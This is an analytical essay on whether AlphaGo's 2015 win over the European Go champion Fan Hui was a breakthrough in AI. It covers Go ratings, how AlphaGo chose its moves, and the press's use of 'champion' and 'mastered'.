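# Whether Beating a Mid-Ranked Go Professional Was a Breakthrough, and What Game Victories Show About Progress in AI

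## The match against Fan Hui and how strength at Go is measured

AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London-based AI company DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat the professional player Fan Hui by five games to nil in October 2015. No program had beaten a professional before on the full-sized board without a head start. When DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, some people called it a breakthrough in AI. Others pointed out that hundreds of players ranked above Fan, and held that only a win over one of the best would count. A third group doubted that any win at a board game shows much about intelligence in general.

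In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it by surrounding it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are short, but a game can go in an enormous number of ways. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's announcement of the result, puts the search space at more than a googol (a one followed by a hundred zeros) times that of chess. A chess player has 20 possible first moves, while a Go player has 361, or 55 if one ignores mirror images and rotations. Jon Diamond, who worked on Go programs at London University some forty years earlier, argued in the British Go Association's *Major Step Forward in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the larger choice at each move and the greater length of a game made Go an order of magnitude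 harder to program than chess.

Size was only half of the trouble. A chess program can judge a position tolerably well by counting pieces, since a side that has lost its queen for nothing is usually losing. Go stones are all alike. What a stone is worth depends on whether the group around it survives, and that may turn on a fight that has not started yet. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the *Nature* paper that describes AlphaGo, name both obstacles, the search space and the difficulty of evaluating positions. A program that cannot read to the end of the game, and cannot tell in the middle who is ahead, has very little to go on. (AlphaGo used neural networks to propose moves and to estimate the winner.)

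### Ranks, handicaps and ratings

Amateur Go grades count down to 1 kyu as a player improves, then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. One grade is worth roughly one handicap stone, so a 1-dan amateur playing a 4-dan puts three black stones on the board before White's first move, which should make the game close. A game without handicap stones is called an even game, though White still gets a few points at the final count to make up for Black moving first. Programmers also long used handicap stones to measure their programs' strength. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a professional of the highest grade, with a four-stone handicap in its favor.

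Professional dan ranks run from 1 to 9 on a separate scale from amateur ranks, and a professional 2-dan is far stronger than an amateur 2-dan. Professional ranks are much closer together in strength than amateur ones, and players generally keep them for life, so they are a poor guide to current form. A veteran 9-dan may well lose to a low-ranked teenager.

For finer comparisons Go players borrow the Elo rating from chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the expected score of a game between them, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

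$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

For a player with a 200-point lead, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Since 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76, so the stronger player should win about 76 games in a hundred. With a 400-point lead, the figure is about 91, and with equal ratings it is 50.

The formula is easier to understand as odds. A lead of 200 points gives odds of about 3.2 to 1, a lead of 400 gives 10 to 1, and adding rating differences multiplies the odds. If Anna is 200 points above Boris and Boris is 200 above Clara, then Anna is a 10 to 1 favourite against Clara, even if the two have never played each other. This rule lets a rating list rank people who have no games in common, but it is an assumption that works well only if enough games link the different groups of players, and it is less reliable in Fan Hui's case.

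### Fan Hui and the figure of 633

Fan was born in Xi'an, China, in 1981 and became a professional in 1996. He moved to France in 2000, became coach of the French national team in 2005, and won the European championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015. He was a professional 2-dan at the time of the match. Silver and Hassabis called him an elite professional, but Business Insider's *Google's Go win was a massive step forward for AI* ranked him 633rd in the world, citing Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a frequent critic of claims about AI. Afflictor's blog post *The Go Journey Is Still Not Over* reproduces the passage, in which Marcus adds that Go "is scarcely a sport in Europe".

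Marcus names no ranking list there, and Go has no official one. The number very probably comes from Go Ratings, a website that ranks the world's active players, though the evidence is indirect. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, *Wired* reported that Fan had climbed from 633rd to around 300th by March 2016. In the thread *Fan Hui* on the Go forum Life in 19x19, longshanks quoted a similar claim from the *Telegraph*, that Fan had jumped from 600th to 300th in three months. Uberdude, a strong British amateur, replied that the jump was a "meaningless blip in goratings" and that the site had since corrected Fan's place to 521st. So the 300 came from Go Ratings, and the 633 looks like an earlier ranking from the same site. The best-known rival list, compiled by the Korean statistician Bae Taeil, stopped at the top hundred.

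Go Ratings is run by Rémi Coulom, the computer scientist who devised Monte Carlo tree search, the method of sampling continuations that AlphaGo also used. Posting as Rémi on the same forum, he launched the list in July 2015. It uses game records from go4go.net and a method that Coulom calls whole-history rating. Renju News' *Whole-History Rating (WHR) and Renju Rating* contrasts this method with ordinary Elo, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game but doesn't revise their earlier ratings. Whole-history rating fits all players' ratings at every date to all the games at once, so a game someone plays next month can change the estimate of how strong they were last year.

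The list therefore measures performance in recorded games that go4go.net managed to collect. The keeper of that collection told the forum that it covered nearly all major tournaments from the main stage onwards but few preliminary rounds. Coulom's impression was that it included almost all the games of strong players but not those of weaker players. In a later thread, he explained that the list weakly assumes a rating of 2,000 points for newcomers, which matters most for players with few games. The list also includes some amateurs. A ranking of 633rd in the world therefore means roughly 633rd among active players with games in one database.

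A recent version of Fan's Go Ratings page shows only fourteen games before he met AlphaGo, five wins and nine losses, with none from his European titles of 2013 and 2014. Go Ratings revises past ratings, so his numbers in January 2016 may have been somewhat different. All five wins came against opponents rated at least 120 points below him, and all nine losses against opponents at least 169 points above. Because he played no one close to his own level, these results place him between about 2,910 and 3,190 points but do little to narrow that range. Go Ratings has him at 3,034, not far from the middle.

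Places on the list are also cheap at that depth. When Uberdude gave Fan's place as 521st, he put Jiang Mingjiu, a Chinese 7-dan living in America, at 702nd. The two stand about 180 points apart on Fan's page, so a place was worth roughly one point, and an error of a hundred points would shift a player by a hundred places or so. (The pair also illustrate how little professional dan ranks settle: the 2-dan was the favourite over the 7-dan, beat him in December 2014 and lost to him in February 2016.)

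There is some reason to think the list also compared European and Asian players inaccurately. Uberdude estimated that Fan lost to the top European players only once in every five to ten games. Under the Elo formula, that implies a lead of about 240 to 380 points, but Fan's lead on Go Ratings over two of the three Europeans he beat in 2015 is only about 120. Either the Europeans' ratings were too high, Fan's was too low, or Uberdude overestimated Fan's results. Another poster in the thread, hyperpape, would not trust any rating on this list until a player had at least a dozen games against Asian professionals, with either a few wins or many losses to the lower-ranked ones. Fan had two wins, both over players well below the main field.

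The exact figure therefore deserves little weight, but even allowing for all of these doubts, Fan was far below the best players. In 2013 he lost to Park Junghwan of South Korea, whose rating was then 623 points higher. Under the rating formula, a player that far behind would win about three games in a hundred. Even if Fan's rating was 150 points too low, he would have won only about six. "Mid-ranked professional" is a fair label for a player who dominated Europe but whom nobody expected to challenge the contenders for world titles.

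### The match in London

DeepMind invited Fan to its London office, where he and AlphaGo played in private from 5 to 9 October 2015. They played a formal game each morning and an informal one each afternoon, and the British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, a summary by the referee, treats the two sets of games as separate matches. In the formal games, each side had one hour, followed by three 30-second periods of overtime, called byoyomi. A player uses up a period only by taking more than 30 seconds over a move, and loses once all the periods are gone. The informal games had no main time, only the three overtime periods.

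AlphaGo won all five formal games. Fan lost the first by 2.5 points after 272 moves and resigned the other four, none of which went beyond 214. He won two of the five informal games, which the widely reported score of 5–0 leaves out. Over all ten games, AlphaGo won 8–2. Each player had an hour in the formal games, which is short by professional standards. Players in major title matches may have several hours, so even the formal games tested a fairly quick form of Go.

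For the formal games, DeepMind used the large version of the program, which ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors across many machines. All five games were even, and no program had previously beaten a professional on equal terms on the full board. Earlier wins against professionals had come on small boards or with handicap stones.

Toby Manning, treasurer of the British Go Association, refereed the match. The British Go Journal's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016) describes him as independent and the association as "not officially involved". In the association's press release, he said that the games took place "under full tournament conditions" and that Fan suffered no disadvantage from facing a machine. In the same release, the association thanks DeepMind for some sponsorship given in recognition of its part in organising the match.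 This seems slightly inconsistent with the insert's description, but nobody has disputed the conditions or the scores because of it.

The players and officials kept the result quiet until 27 January 2016, when DeepMind announced it to coincide with the paper in *Nature*. DeepMind also announced that AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol, one of the few top players who competed for world titles, in Seoul in March. By then the program was nearly four months older than when it beat Fan, and people had only about six weeks to argue about what that win meant before the Seoul match provided new evidence.

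### Three questions under one word

The BBC reported in a headline that Google had achieved an AI "breakthrough", and Marcus objected to the headline in a passage that Afflictor reproduces. People on both sides applied the word "breakthrough", or refused to apply it, to at least three different things.

One kind of breakthrough is in strength. A program makes one if it reaches a level of play that no program had reached before, and games and ratings can establish whether it did. People disagree about which level matters. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work on the champion checkers program Chinook, said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that the real achievement would come when AlphaGo played someone "in the true top echelon".

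A result can be new and still arrive when the earlier rate of improvement suggested it would. To call it a sudden jump, we need to know how fast programs had been improving and what informed people had predicted. Manning told Scientific American that Go players had expected computers to need "another 10 years or so" to reach professional level. He had also expected Fan to win.

The remaining sense is generality, or whether the method works on anything besides Go. Silver and Hassabis considered it most significant that AlphaGo relied on general machine learning techniques instead of hand-written rules, and they hoped to apply those techniques to problems such as climate modelling. Confirming that hope requires results in other fields, not more wins at Go.

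Any combination of answers is possible. A program might set a new standard of play on schedule through faster hardware alone, or a widely useful method might first appear in a mediocre player. Schaeffer denied that this was "a Deep Blue moment", meaning the defeat of the world chess champion in 1997, but said that the gap to the top humans had "shrunk enormously". When Marcus answered the headlines with the number 633, he addressed the program's strength but not DeepMind's claim about general methods. He challenged that claim separately by arguing that skill at Go might not transfer.

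## The case that the first even win over a professional was a breakthrough

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and ran DeepMind, said in the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016) that Go had been the "holy grail" of AI since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. People outside DeepMind, who had less reason to praise its result, were nearly as enthusiastic. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, told the Taipei Times (2016) that it was a "large, sudden leap in strength". David Fotland, who had written his own Go program, used the word "unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. An independent expert called the result a breakthrough for AI in BBC News' *Google achieves AI 'breakthrough' by beating Go champion*, which gives some outside support to the headline that annoyed Marcus.

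Those who call the win a breakthrough point to the record of earlier programs, AlphaGo's design, and how it learned to judge positions. These arguments aren't equally strong, and they don't all support the same sense of "breakthrough".

### From nine stones to none

Before 2015, programs beat professionals on the full board only when the professional gave them a head start. Diamond's history of computer Go in the British Go Journal records how the head start shrank, and BuzzFeed News' *Google Beats Facebook In The Race To Defeat The Ancient Game Go* also reports a game from 2014.

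| Date | Program | Professional opponent | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | an 8-dan | 9 |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | a 4-dan | 8 |
| 2009 | MoGo and Many Faces of Go | not named | 7 |
| 2010–11 | Zen | not named | 6 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9-dan | 5, then 4 |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9-dan | 4 |
| June 2013 | Zen | not named | 3 |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda | 4 |
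| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, 2-dan | 0 |

Single exhibition games are a noisy measure of a program's strength. Zen beat Takemiya by eleven points with five stones and then by twenty with only four, though the smaller handicap should have made winning harder. Diamond also doubted how seriously professionals took these games. Accounts differ on how low the handicap had gone before AlphaGo. Julian Schrittwieser, who wrote the *Nature* paper with Silver and colleagues, considered Crazy Stone's four-stone win of 2013 unsurpassed, while Diamond lists a three-stone win by Zen three months later. The disagreement hardly affects the present argument, because even three stones is a large head start.

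Games against strong amateurs give a better idea of where the other programs stood. Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur and eleven times German champion, beat Crazy Stone in a best-of-five match in 2014. In October 2015 he beat Zen by three games to one. Zen was one of the two best programs known to the public and had won the Computer Olympiad every year since 2011, though Crazy Stone had not competed. In the same month that Zen lost to Dickhut, AlphaGo, which had not yet been announced, beat Fan Hui, a professional.

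Beating a professional was a goal of computer Go long before DeepMind achieved it. From 1987, the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered prizes to programs that could beat trainee professionals, who were about as strong as 6-dan amateurs. The fewer handicap stones a program needed, the more it could win, up to 40 million Taiwanese dollars (over a million US dollars) for an even game. When the sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament, programs had claimed only the prizes for handicaps of eleven stones or more.

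The comparison is imperfect because the opponents changed as well as the handicap, so some of the drop from three or four stones to none may reflect a weaker opponent. That is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because DeepMind's games against other programs, which involved no professionals, point to a gap of about the same size.

This is a good argument about playing strength. AlphaGo reached a level that no program had publicly reached before, in five formal games under a neutral referee. How much that level matters is a separate dispute, and so is whether most people had thought it at least a decade away.

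### How AlphaGo chose its moves

The second argument concerns the method. Most Go programs of the time already used Monte Carlo tree search, which offers a crude but effective way to judge a position. The program plays the game out from that position many times, using random or nearly random moves, and counts the wins. If Black wins 70 out of 100 of these games, Black is probably ahead. But random games give misleading results in positions that depend on one exact sequence of moves, which are common in Go. Schrittwieser called the method's arrival, around 2007, the first major breakthrough in computer Go, but added that programs started to level off again fairly soon.

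DeepMind kept the tree search and added two neural networks, which it trained in three stages.

The first component was the policy network, which takes a description of the board and assigns a probability to each possible move. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, DeepMind trained the network on 30 million positions from 160,000 recorded games. For each position, the training procedure adjusted the network's connections to make the move the human had played a little more probable. Silver and Hassabis reported that the trained network could predict the human move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%. A perfect score is neither achievable nor desirable, since several moves are often about equally good and some recorded moves are mistakes.

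The magazine article attributes the training moves to professionals, but the British Go Journal traces the games to KGS, an online server where amateurs also play. DeepMind (2017) later described the training games of its early versions as a mixture of amateur and professional games. If amateurs played many of the games, imitation alone is an even less likely explanation for a 5–0 win over a professional.

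In the second stage, DeepMind had a copy of the policy network play against other versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. This stage used reinforcement learning, so the network learned only from the results of games and no longer from matching human moves.

The third stage produced the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The human games were of limited use here because the 30 million positions came from only 160,000 games, or nearly 190 positions per game, and all the positions from one game share a single result. A network can do well on such data by memorising games, without learning to judge positions. DeepMind therefore had the improved policy network play against itself and took 30 million positions, each from a separate game. Silver and Hassabis wrote that people had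 believed this kind of evaluation was impossible in Go.

During a real game, the tree search combines the two networks. It explores possible continuations one at a time, always starting from the current position. At each step down the tree it follows the move with the highest score, where

$$\text{score} = Q + c\,\frac{P}{1+N}$$

*Q* is the average result of earlier explorations through this move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. It is 0 if the search hasn't tried the move. *P* is the probability the policy network gave the move, *N* is the number of times the search has already followed it, and *c* is a factor that is the same for every move in the position.

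Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 0.40 and another 0.04. At first the search strongly favors the likely move. After nine visits, the second term for that move has shrunk from 0.40*c* to 0.04*c*, the same as for the unvisited move. If the likely move has on average been losing by then, its *Q* is below zero and the search switches to the unlikely one. The network's probabilities therefore determine which moves the program tries first, but bad results can redirect the search.

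When an exploration reaches a position that is new to the tree, the program averages the value network's estimate of the position with the result of a fast playout in the older Monte Carlo style. It uses this average to update *Q* for every move on the path. When its time for the turn is up, it plays the move it has explored most often.

With this guidance, AlphaGo could manage with far less searching than a chess machine. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second, and by Silver and Hassabis's account it searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did. (The design also has a side effect that matters for reading scores. AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin, so it would rather have a 90% chance of winning by two points than an 85% chance of winning by fifty. Fan's narrow loss in the first formal game is therefore poor evidence that he came close.)

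### What DeepMind's own tests found

Before inviting Fan, DeepMind ran a tournament between AlphaGo, on a single machine, and the leading Go programs, including Crazy Stone and Zen. AlphaGo lost one game. Its winning rate was 99.8% whether the total was 500 games, as Silver and Hassabis said, or 495, as Scientific American reported at the time.

Under the Elo formula, 494 wins to one loss implies a lead of nearly 1,080 points. That figure is not very reliable, because it depends on a single game. With five losses instead of one, the lead would have been about 800. The record also combines games against opponents of different strengths. Still, 800 points is far more than the gap between Fan and Park Junghwan, one of the best players in the world.

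DeepMind then gave the other programs four handicap stones, or free moves at the start of each game, and AlphaGo still beat them. The best earlier programs had needed three or four stones to beat a professional, which suggests that AlphaGo was already at roughly professional strength before it played Fan. This inference is loose, since a stone may be worth more or less between two programs than between a program and a person, but the two lines of evidence are consistent and largely independent. The version that played Fan ran on many machines and was stronger still, winning 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

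In another test, the policy network played the move it rated highest, without searching ahead. Silver and Hassabis wrote that it could defeat state-of-the-art programs that built enormous search trees. In the *Nature* paper's main test, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a free program weaker than Crazy Stone and Zen. Some accounts have exaggerated this into a win over every existing program. The result is still remarkable, because a program that examined no sequences of moves beat one that examined a great many. This suggests that much of what people call intuition in Go can be learned from examples.

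DeepMind also tested AlphaGo with parts of the program switched off. When it judged positions using only the value network or only playouts, it remained competitive with the best other programs, but it was stronger when it used both. The value network therefore did not make the older method of playouts redundant.

Surprisingly, the policy network trained to imitate humans worked better within the tree search than the one that had improved through self-play. DeepMind's researchers guessed that the imitating network proposed a more varied set of moves for the search to explore. Self-play therefore helped the finished program only indirectly, through the games used to train the value network. Scientific American called self-play the feature that made the difference, which seems too strong a claim for the program that beat Fan.

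### How new the method was

The same article denied that AlphaGo's algorithms contained "any genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs", and attributed the program's success to good engineering with established techniques. This view has considerable merit, since tree search of this kind was nearly ten years old, and Diamond's history mentions WinHonte, a Go program that used neural networks as early as 2005.

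Other teams were also making quick gains with some of the methods AlphaGo used. Miles Brundage pointed to two of them in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published the day before the Seoul match. One or two people at Facebook had built darkforest, which combined a neural network with tree search and had climbed two or three amateur ranks in a few months, to 5-dan on KGS. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range there in January 2016, reportedly after its programmer added neural networks. Both programs were still much weaker than AlphaGo.

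Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks at the University of Montreal, thought the main novelty was how DeepMind had combined the ingredients. Jonathan Schaeffer did not accept that the match was a Deep Blue moment, but he found the approach simpler and more elegant than earlier ones and called it "a huge leap forward". Tests with parts of the program removed support Bengio's view, because no single component explains the program's strength and even the most familiar one, the playouts, still contributed to it.

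The method, then, was a new combination of existing techniques. Its novelty helps explain the rise in playing strength, along with the hardware, which Brundage thought was responsible for a good part of it. But this doesn't show that the method works for anything besides Go, so people who moved from "DeepMind found a new way to play Go" to "DeepMind made a breakthrough in AI" needed a further premise.

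### Learned judgement and hand-made parts

They usually argued from the premise that AlphaGo had learned its skill at Go. Diamond made the argument most clearly in the British Go Association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui*. Deep Blue relied on a hand-written evaluation function and AlphaGo did not, which Diamond said "surely" meant that the technology would be useful in other fields. Hassabis drew the same contrast when he told Scientific American that the program had "picked up things for itself".

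This reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A formula for weighing bishops against rooks is useless outside chess, but a training procedure that turns examples into judgement might work on any subject with enough examples. Hassabis suggested to the Taipei Times that it could be applied wherever there was a large amount of data to make sense of. In the second game of the match, AlphaGo played a long and difficult joseki, one of the standard sequences of corner moves that human players memorise. Go programs have often stored joseki in a library, but Toby Manning, the referee, learned that AlphaGo had no such library. It could presumably play the sequence because it had met the pattern so often in its training games.

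Some reports exaggerated. The Taipei Times said that nobody had explicitly told the program the rules. That cannot be right for AlphaGo, because a tree search cannot simulate play without rules for which moves are legal and who has won.

Brundage made the more serious objection that AlphaGo's tree search used some hand-designed features, a point he thought observers often missed. DeepMind's programmers also processed the board before the networks saw it, for instance by marking certain well-known shapes. They trained the system in stages, in an order they chose, rather than end to end, meaning in one continuous process from raw input to final move. According to Brundage, the people who made these choices, including David Silver and Aja Huang, knew a great deal about both Go and Go programming and used that knowledge to find a design that would work.

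The 30 million human moves also represent a huge amount of expert knowledge about a single game, although nobody wrote them down as rules. Few other problems come with comparable knowledge.

The hand-made features only slightly weaken the specific contrast with Deep Blue. Go programmers had failed for decades to write code that could judge well who was ahead, and AlphaGo's value network learned to do this from the results of games. The hand-made features helped the program detect things on the board and play out games quickly, but they didn't specify what a position was worth. Diamond's statement about the evaluation function therefore stands, with the small reservation that the playouts, which had hand-made features of their own, supplied half of each evaluation. Silver and Hassabis's broader claim, that AlphaGo did without hand-written rules, needs more qualification. It is true of the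 core of the program but misleading about how much human knowledge of Go went into the rest.

The objection has more force when applied to generality. If the argument is that DeepMind's method will carry over to other problems, it matters how much work people must redo for each new one. Brundage pointed to DQN, an earlier DeepMind program that had learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. If the company had simply applied DQN to Go and beaten Fan, that would have been strong evidence of a general method. Instead, Hassabis told the Taipei Times, a team of two or three people grew to fifteen and spent about eighteen months on Go. Brundage thought ideas from such a project might still prove widely useful, but in March 2016 he considered it too early to say.

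## The case that only a win over the best players would count

Jonathan Schaeffer thought highly of AlphaGo's design, but he did not accept that computers had caught up with people at Go. He told Scientific American that Deep Blue began beating chess grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took another eight years to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. (The 1989 machine was a forerunner called Deep Thought.) Grandmaster is the highest title in chess, but a program that beats many grandmasters may still be far from beating the best of them. By this comparison, AlphaGo in October 2015 was roughly where chess machines had been in 1989.

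Schaeffer thought DeepMind might close the gap "within a year or two" with more work and computing power, and he didn't expect another eight-year wait. He would still have bet on Lee Sedol to win the match in March. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who had learned to play very well very quickly but lacked experience, which "counts for a lot" in chess and checkers.

The experience Schaeffer had in mind was probably games against strong people who are looking for a program's weaknesses. Hassabis told reporters that the program had needed millions of games to become an expert where a person needs thousands, according to Rosen's *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go*, but it had played nearly all of them against itself. Ten games against Fan in five days added little of the experience Schaeffer meant. David Silver conceded something similar in the same Scientific American article, saying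 that humans have "a lot of tricks up their sleeve" that his team could not train against.

### How much a 5–0 score leaves open

The rating formula gives Schaeffer's caution some support. If AlphaGo had been only 200 points stronger than Fan, it would have won about 76% of games against him and had about a one in four chance of winning five in a row (0.76^5 ≈ 0.25). Against Park Junghwan, who was rated 623 points above Fan, the same program would have been 423 points behind and won about 8% of games. So a program could quite easily sweep a match against Fan and then lose badly to a top player.

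The score doesn't show that AlphaGo was that weak, though. A program 1,000 points stronger than Fan would also have won 5–0. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected reactions from AI researchers, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Russell found it hard to say whether the event was as big as Kasparov's defeat, because the best Go players were considerably stronger than Fan. But Fan had not won a single formal game, so Russell would not predict with confidence that human supremacy would last much longer.

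Ian Rogers, an Australian chess grandmaster, called the feat "far less dramatic" than Deep Blue's because Fan could not match the best players of Korea, China and Japan. He also passed on a suggestion that AlphaGo would struggle at the slow time limits used in Japan, where a game can last more than a day and people make fewer mistakes. Rogers was not a neutral observer, and joked that the news had given chess "an ego boost", but he found the 5–0 margin "impressive indeed". Deep Thought had mastered lightning chess before its successor, Deep Blue, coped with classical time limits, and Rogers expected Go players to get only "a modest respite" before AlphaGo could handle slow games too.

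Rosen, by contrast, opened her report for Science News by writing that the victory "rivals" Deep Blue's. She gave no explicit reason but went on to describe Go as much more complicated than chess. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, the company that built Deep Blue, also told Conn that DeepMind had tackled what people believed to be the harder problem. DeepMind took on a harder game than IBM had but a weaker opponent, and there is no agreed way to weigh the difficulty of the game against the strength of the opponent.

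### Marcus on the 633rd-ranked player

Gary Marcus made the best-known version of this argument in an article for the online magazine Backchannel. In a passage that Business Insider quotes, he wrote that so much was at stake in forecasts about AI that people needed to understand "what was and was not yet accomplished". He accepted that DeepMind had made "major progress" but objected to how people described it. A robot that beat the 633rd-ranked tennis professional would be impressive, he argued, but nobody could fairly say that it had "mastered" the game. Yet the BBC had announced a win over a "Go champion", and by his count hundreds of other outlets had run essentially the same headline.

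The doubts about the figure of 633 do not weaken this argument. If Fan was 521st or 300th, several hundred people could still have expected to beat him.

A weakness of the tennis comparison is that it gives the loser's rank, when the question is how good the winner was. Marcus was aware of this, and in the passage Afflictor reproduces, he pointed to a Y Combinator forum discussion suggesting that AlphaGo would rank 279th. A forum estimate is weak evidence, but it would place the program well ahead of the man it had beaten and well short of Lee Sedol.

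The comparison also leaves out earlier robots. Suppose the best tennis robots had always needed a head start of several games in every set to beat any professional, and a new one beat the 633rd-ranked player five times in a row without a head start. Spectators would have good reason to be startled, and the player's ranking would be a minor detail. Marcus compares the machine with the best people, but people who were excited about AlphaGo were often comparing it with the best previous machines, and it was a large advance on those.

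### Where "champion" and "mastered" came from

One of the two words that Marcus disliked was "champion". Fan was the champion of Europe, but the word became misleading when headline writers dropped "European". BBC News left it out of the headline but included it in the first sentence of the story. Scientific American ran the headline "Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time", and *Game over?* (Le Roux, 2016) reported that a computer had beaten a "human champ". This wording is accurate on a generous reading, but a reader who knew nothing about European Go would take it to mean the best player in the world.

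Some writers overstated the win. Brueck (2016), in *Google's AI Has Defeated a World-Class Chinese "Go" Player*, called Fan world-class, which he was not. Engelking (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble*, described an algorithm that could beat a world champion as the holy grail of AI research and told readers to "consider the holy grail found". That was false, since no world champion had yet played AlphaGo.

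The BBC's other contested word, "breakthrough", is easier to defend. It is in quotation marks in the headline because it comes from Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor at Cambridge. He was talking about reinforcement learning, which he thought could help people make decisions, such as a doctor's choice of treatment. Whether he was right about that does not depend on Fan's ranking.

The word "mastered" came from DeepMind, where Silver and colleagues put "Mastering" in the title of their *Nature* paper. In the abstract they claimed only what had happened, that a program had beaten a human professional in the full-sized game for the first time. In the discussion they wrote that AlphaGo "plays at the level of the strongest human players", and a few paragraphs later that it had reached "a professional level". The match supports the claim of a professional level, but it could not support the stronger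 claim because none of the strongest players took part.

Silver and Hassabis were bolder in the company's announcement. They introduced the coming match with Lee Sedol and in the next paragraph said they were "thrilled to have mastered Go". This is hard to reconcile with the post's opening, a history of programs that play "better than the best humans". Their examples included checkers in 1994 and chess in 1997, with Deep Blue's win. If mastering a game means playing better than the best humans, DeepMind had not yet shown that it had mastered Go.

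*Nature*'s news coverage shows how the claim of mastery spread. The reporter wrote that DeepMind "claims that its machine has mastered the game" and added that the machine had yet to play the equivalent of a world champion, according to the text quoted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' blog post *Google can beat a human at Go* (2016). But the headline, *Google AI algorithm masters ancient game of Go* (2016), stated the company's claim as fact. The subheading correctly reported the first defeat of a human professional.

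Editors could have described the match accurately in a headline of ordinary length. SiliconANGLE did so with *Google’s AI beat a professional Go player* (2016). The International Go Federation, which had every reason to know how far Fan was from the top, did so with *Deep Learning Takes Computer Go to the Professional Level*. Marcus was right about both "champion" and "mastered". The press therefore deserves most of the blame for "champion", and DeepMind deserves much of the blame for "mastered".

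### Whether the objection reaches the method or the speed

DeepMind's admirers could still be right about other claims, even though the objection to two words is correct. Bart Selman, another AI researcher Conn consulted, thought Deep Blue "still rules" on absolute performance because it had beaten the world's best human player. But he considered AlphaGo the more significant contribution to AI and machine learning.

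Selman's distinction seems correct. Fan's rank affects the first judgement and leaves the second alone. DeepMind's tests against Zen and Crazy Stone, and its tests with parts of AlphaGo switched off, would have been just as informative if Fan had never come to London. Martin Müller, who had worked on computer Go for more than 30 years, also judged the work by its ideas. In the University of Alberta's *Deep minds master the game of Go*, he recalled often saying that the field was "one or two good ideas away" from challenging the top players. He thought DeepMind had now found them. (His university had trained Silver and was keen to share the credit, so his enthusiasm needs a small discount.)

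Schaeffer also judged AlphaGo's strength and its approach differently. He declined to compare it with Deep Blue but called the approach a huge leap forward. Engelking reports that he described AlphaGo as a first example of an AI with "general intelligence", which is far higher praise than he gave its strength.

Marcus did object to what people said about AlphaGo's method, but his objection would be the same if the program had beaten the world's best player instead of one ranked 633rd. Researchers had argued for decades over whether to build AI from neural networks, which learn from examples, or from explicit symbols and logical rules, as the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy had preferred. Many reports treated the win as a victory for neural networks. Marcus replied that AlphaGo was a hybrid because it also relied on tree search. Selman agreed, but he regarded the merger of deep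 learning with search as the exciting part.

The size of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs doesn't depend on Fan, since DeepMind measured it in games between machines. Whether the result came early is less clear, because accounts differ on which event experts had predicted. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought the defeat of a *professional* was at least a decade away. Hassabis told the BBC that most programmers had expected a win over a *top* professional to take ten years or more. Fan was not a top professional, so the second forecast had not yet been proved wrong in January 2016. The objection therefore has some force against the claim that AlphaGo had beaten the forecasts. Schaeffer's own estimate removes much of that force, because a defeat of the best players within a year or two would still come far sooner than ten years.

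### Why the line should be at the champion

A defender of DeepMind can also ask why the test should be beating the best player. Perfect play is the only threshold that doesn't depend on human ability. In a game like Go, where both players see everything and nothing depends on luck, every position has a definite outcome if neither side makes a mistake. Researchers solve such a game when they work out that outcome and how to achieve it. Schaeffer's group solved checkers in 2007, thirteen years after the game had fallen to computers by Silver and Hassabis's account. In this sense of "solved", Pacific Standard's *The Artificial Intelligence That Solved Go* has the most inflated title of all.

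Nobody could have solved Go by checking every line of play. Silver and colleagues estimated that a typical game lasts about 150 moves with 250 choices at each, so the number of possible sequences of moves has about 360 digits.

Any threshold short of perfect play depends on how well people happen to play. If the hundred best Go players had all retired in 2015, AlphaGo would have been much closer to the top of the human rankings without playing any better. In that sense, the line at the champion is a convention, and so is the line at the first professional. Perfect play would be a poor substitute for either, because programs can far surpass people long before they reach it. Rogers gives the example of the chess computer Hydra, which beat the grandmaster Michael Adams by 5.5 to 0.5 while calculating fewer than ten moves ahead for each side.

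Drawing the line at the champion's level is a convention, but a better one than some others. A program at that level can beat any human player, and a top player is more likely than Fan to expose a weakness that lesser opponents miss. DeepMind had also accepted this line when it wrote that its goal was to beat the best human players. These are good reasons to think that a win over Lee would count for more than a win over Fan. They don't show that the win over Fan counted for nothing, since programmers had their own reasons for wanting to reach professional level and had been trying for decades.

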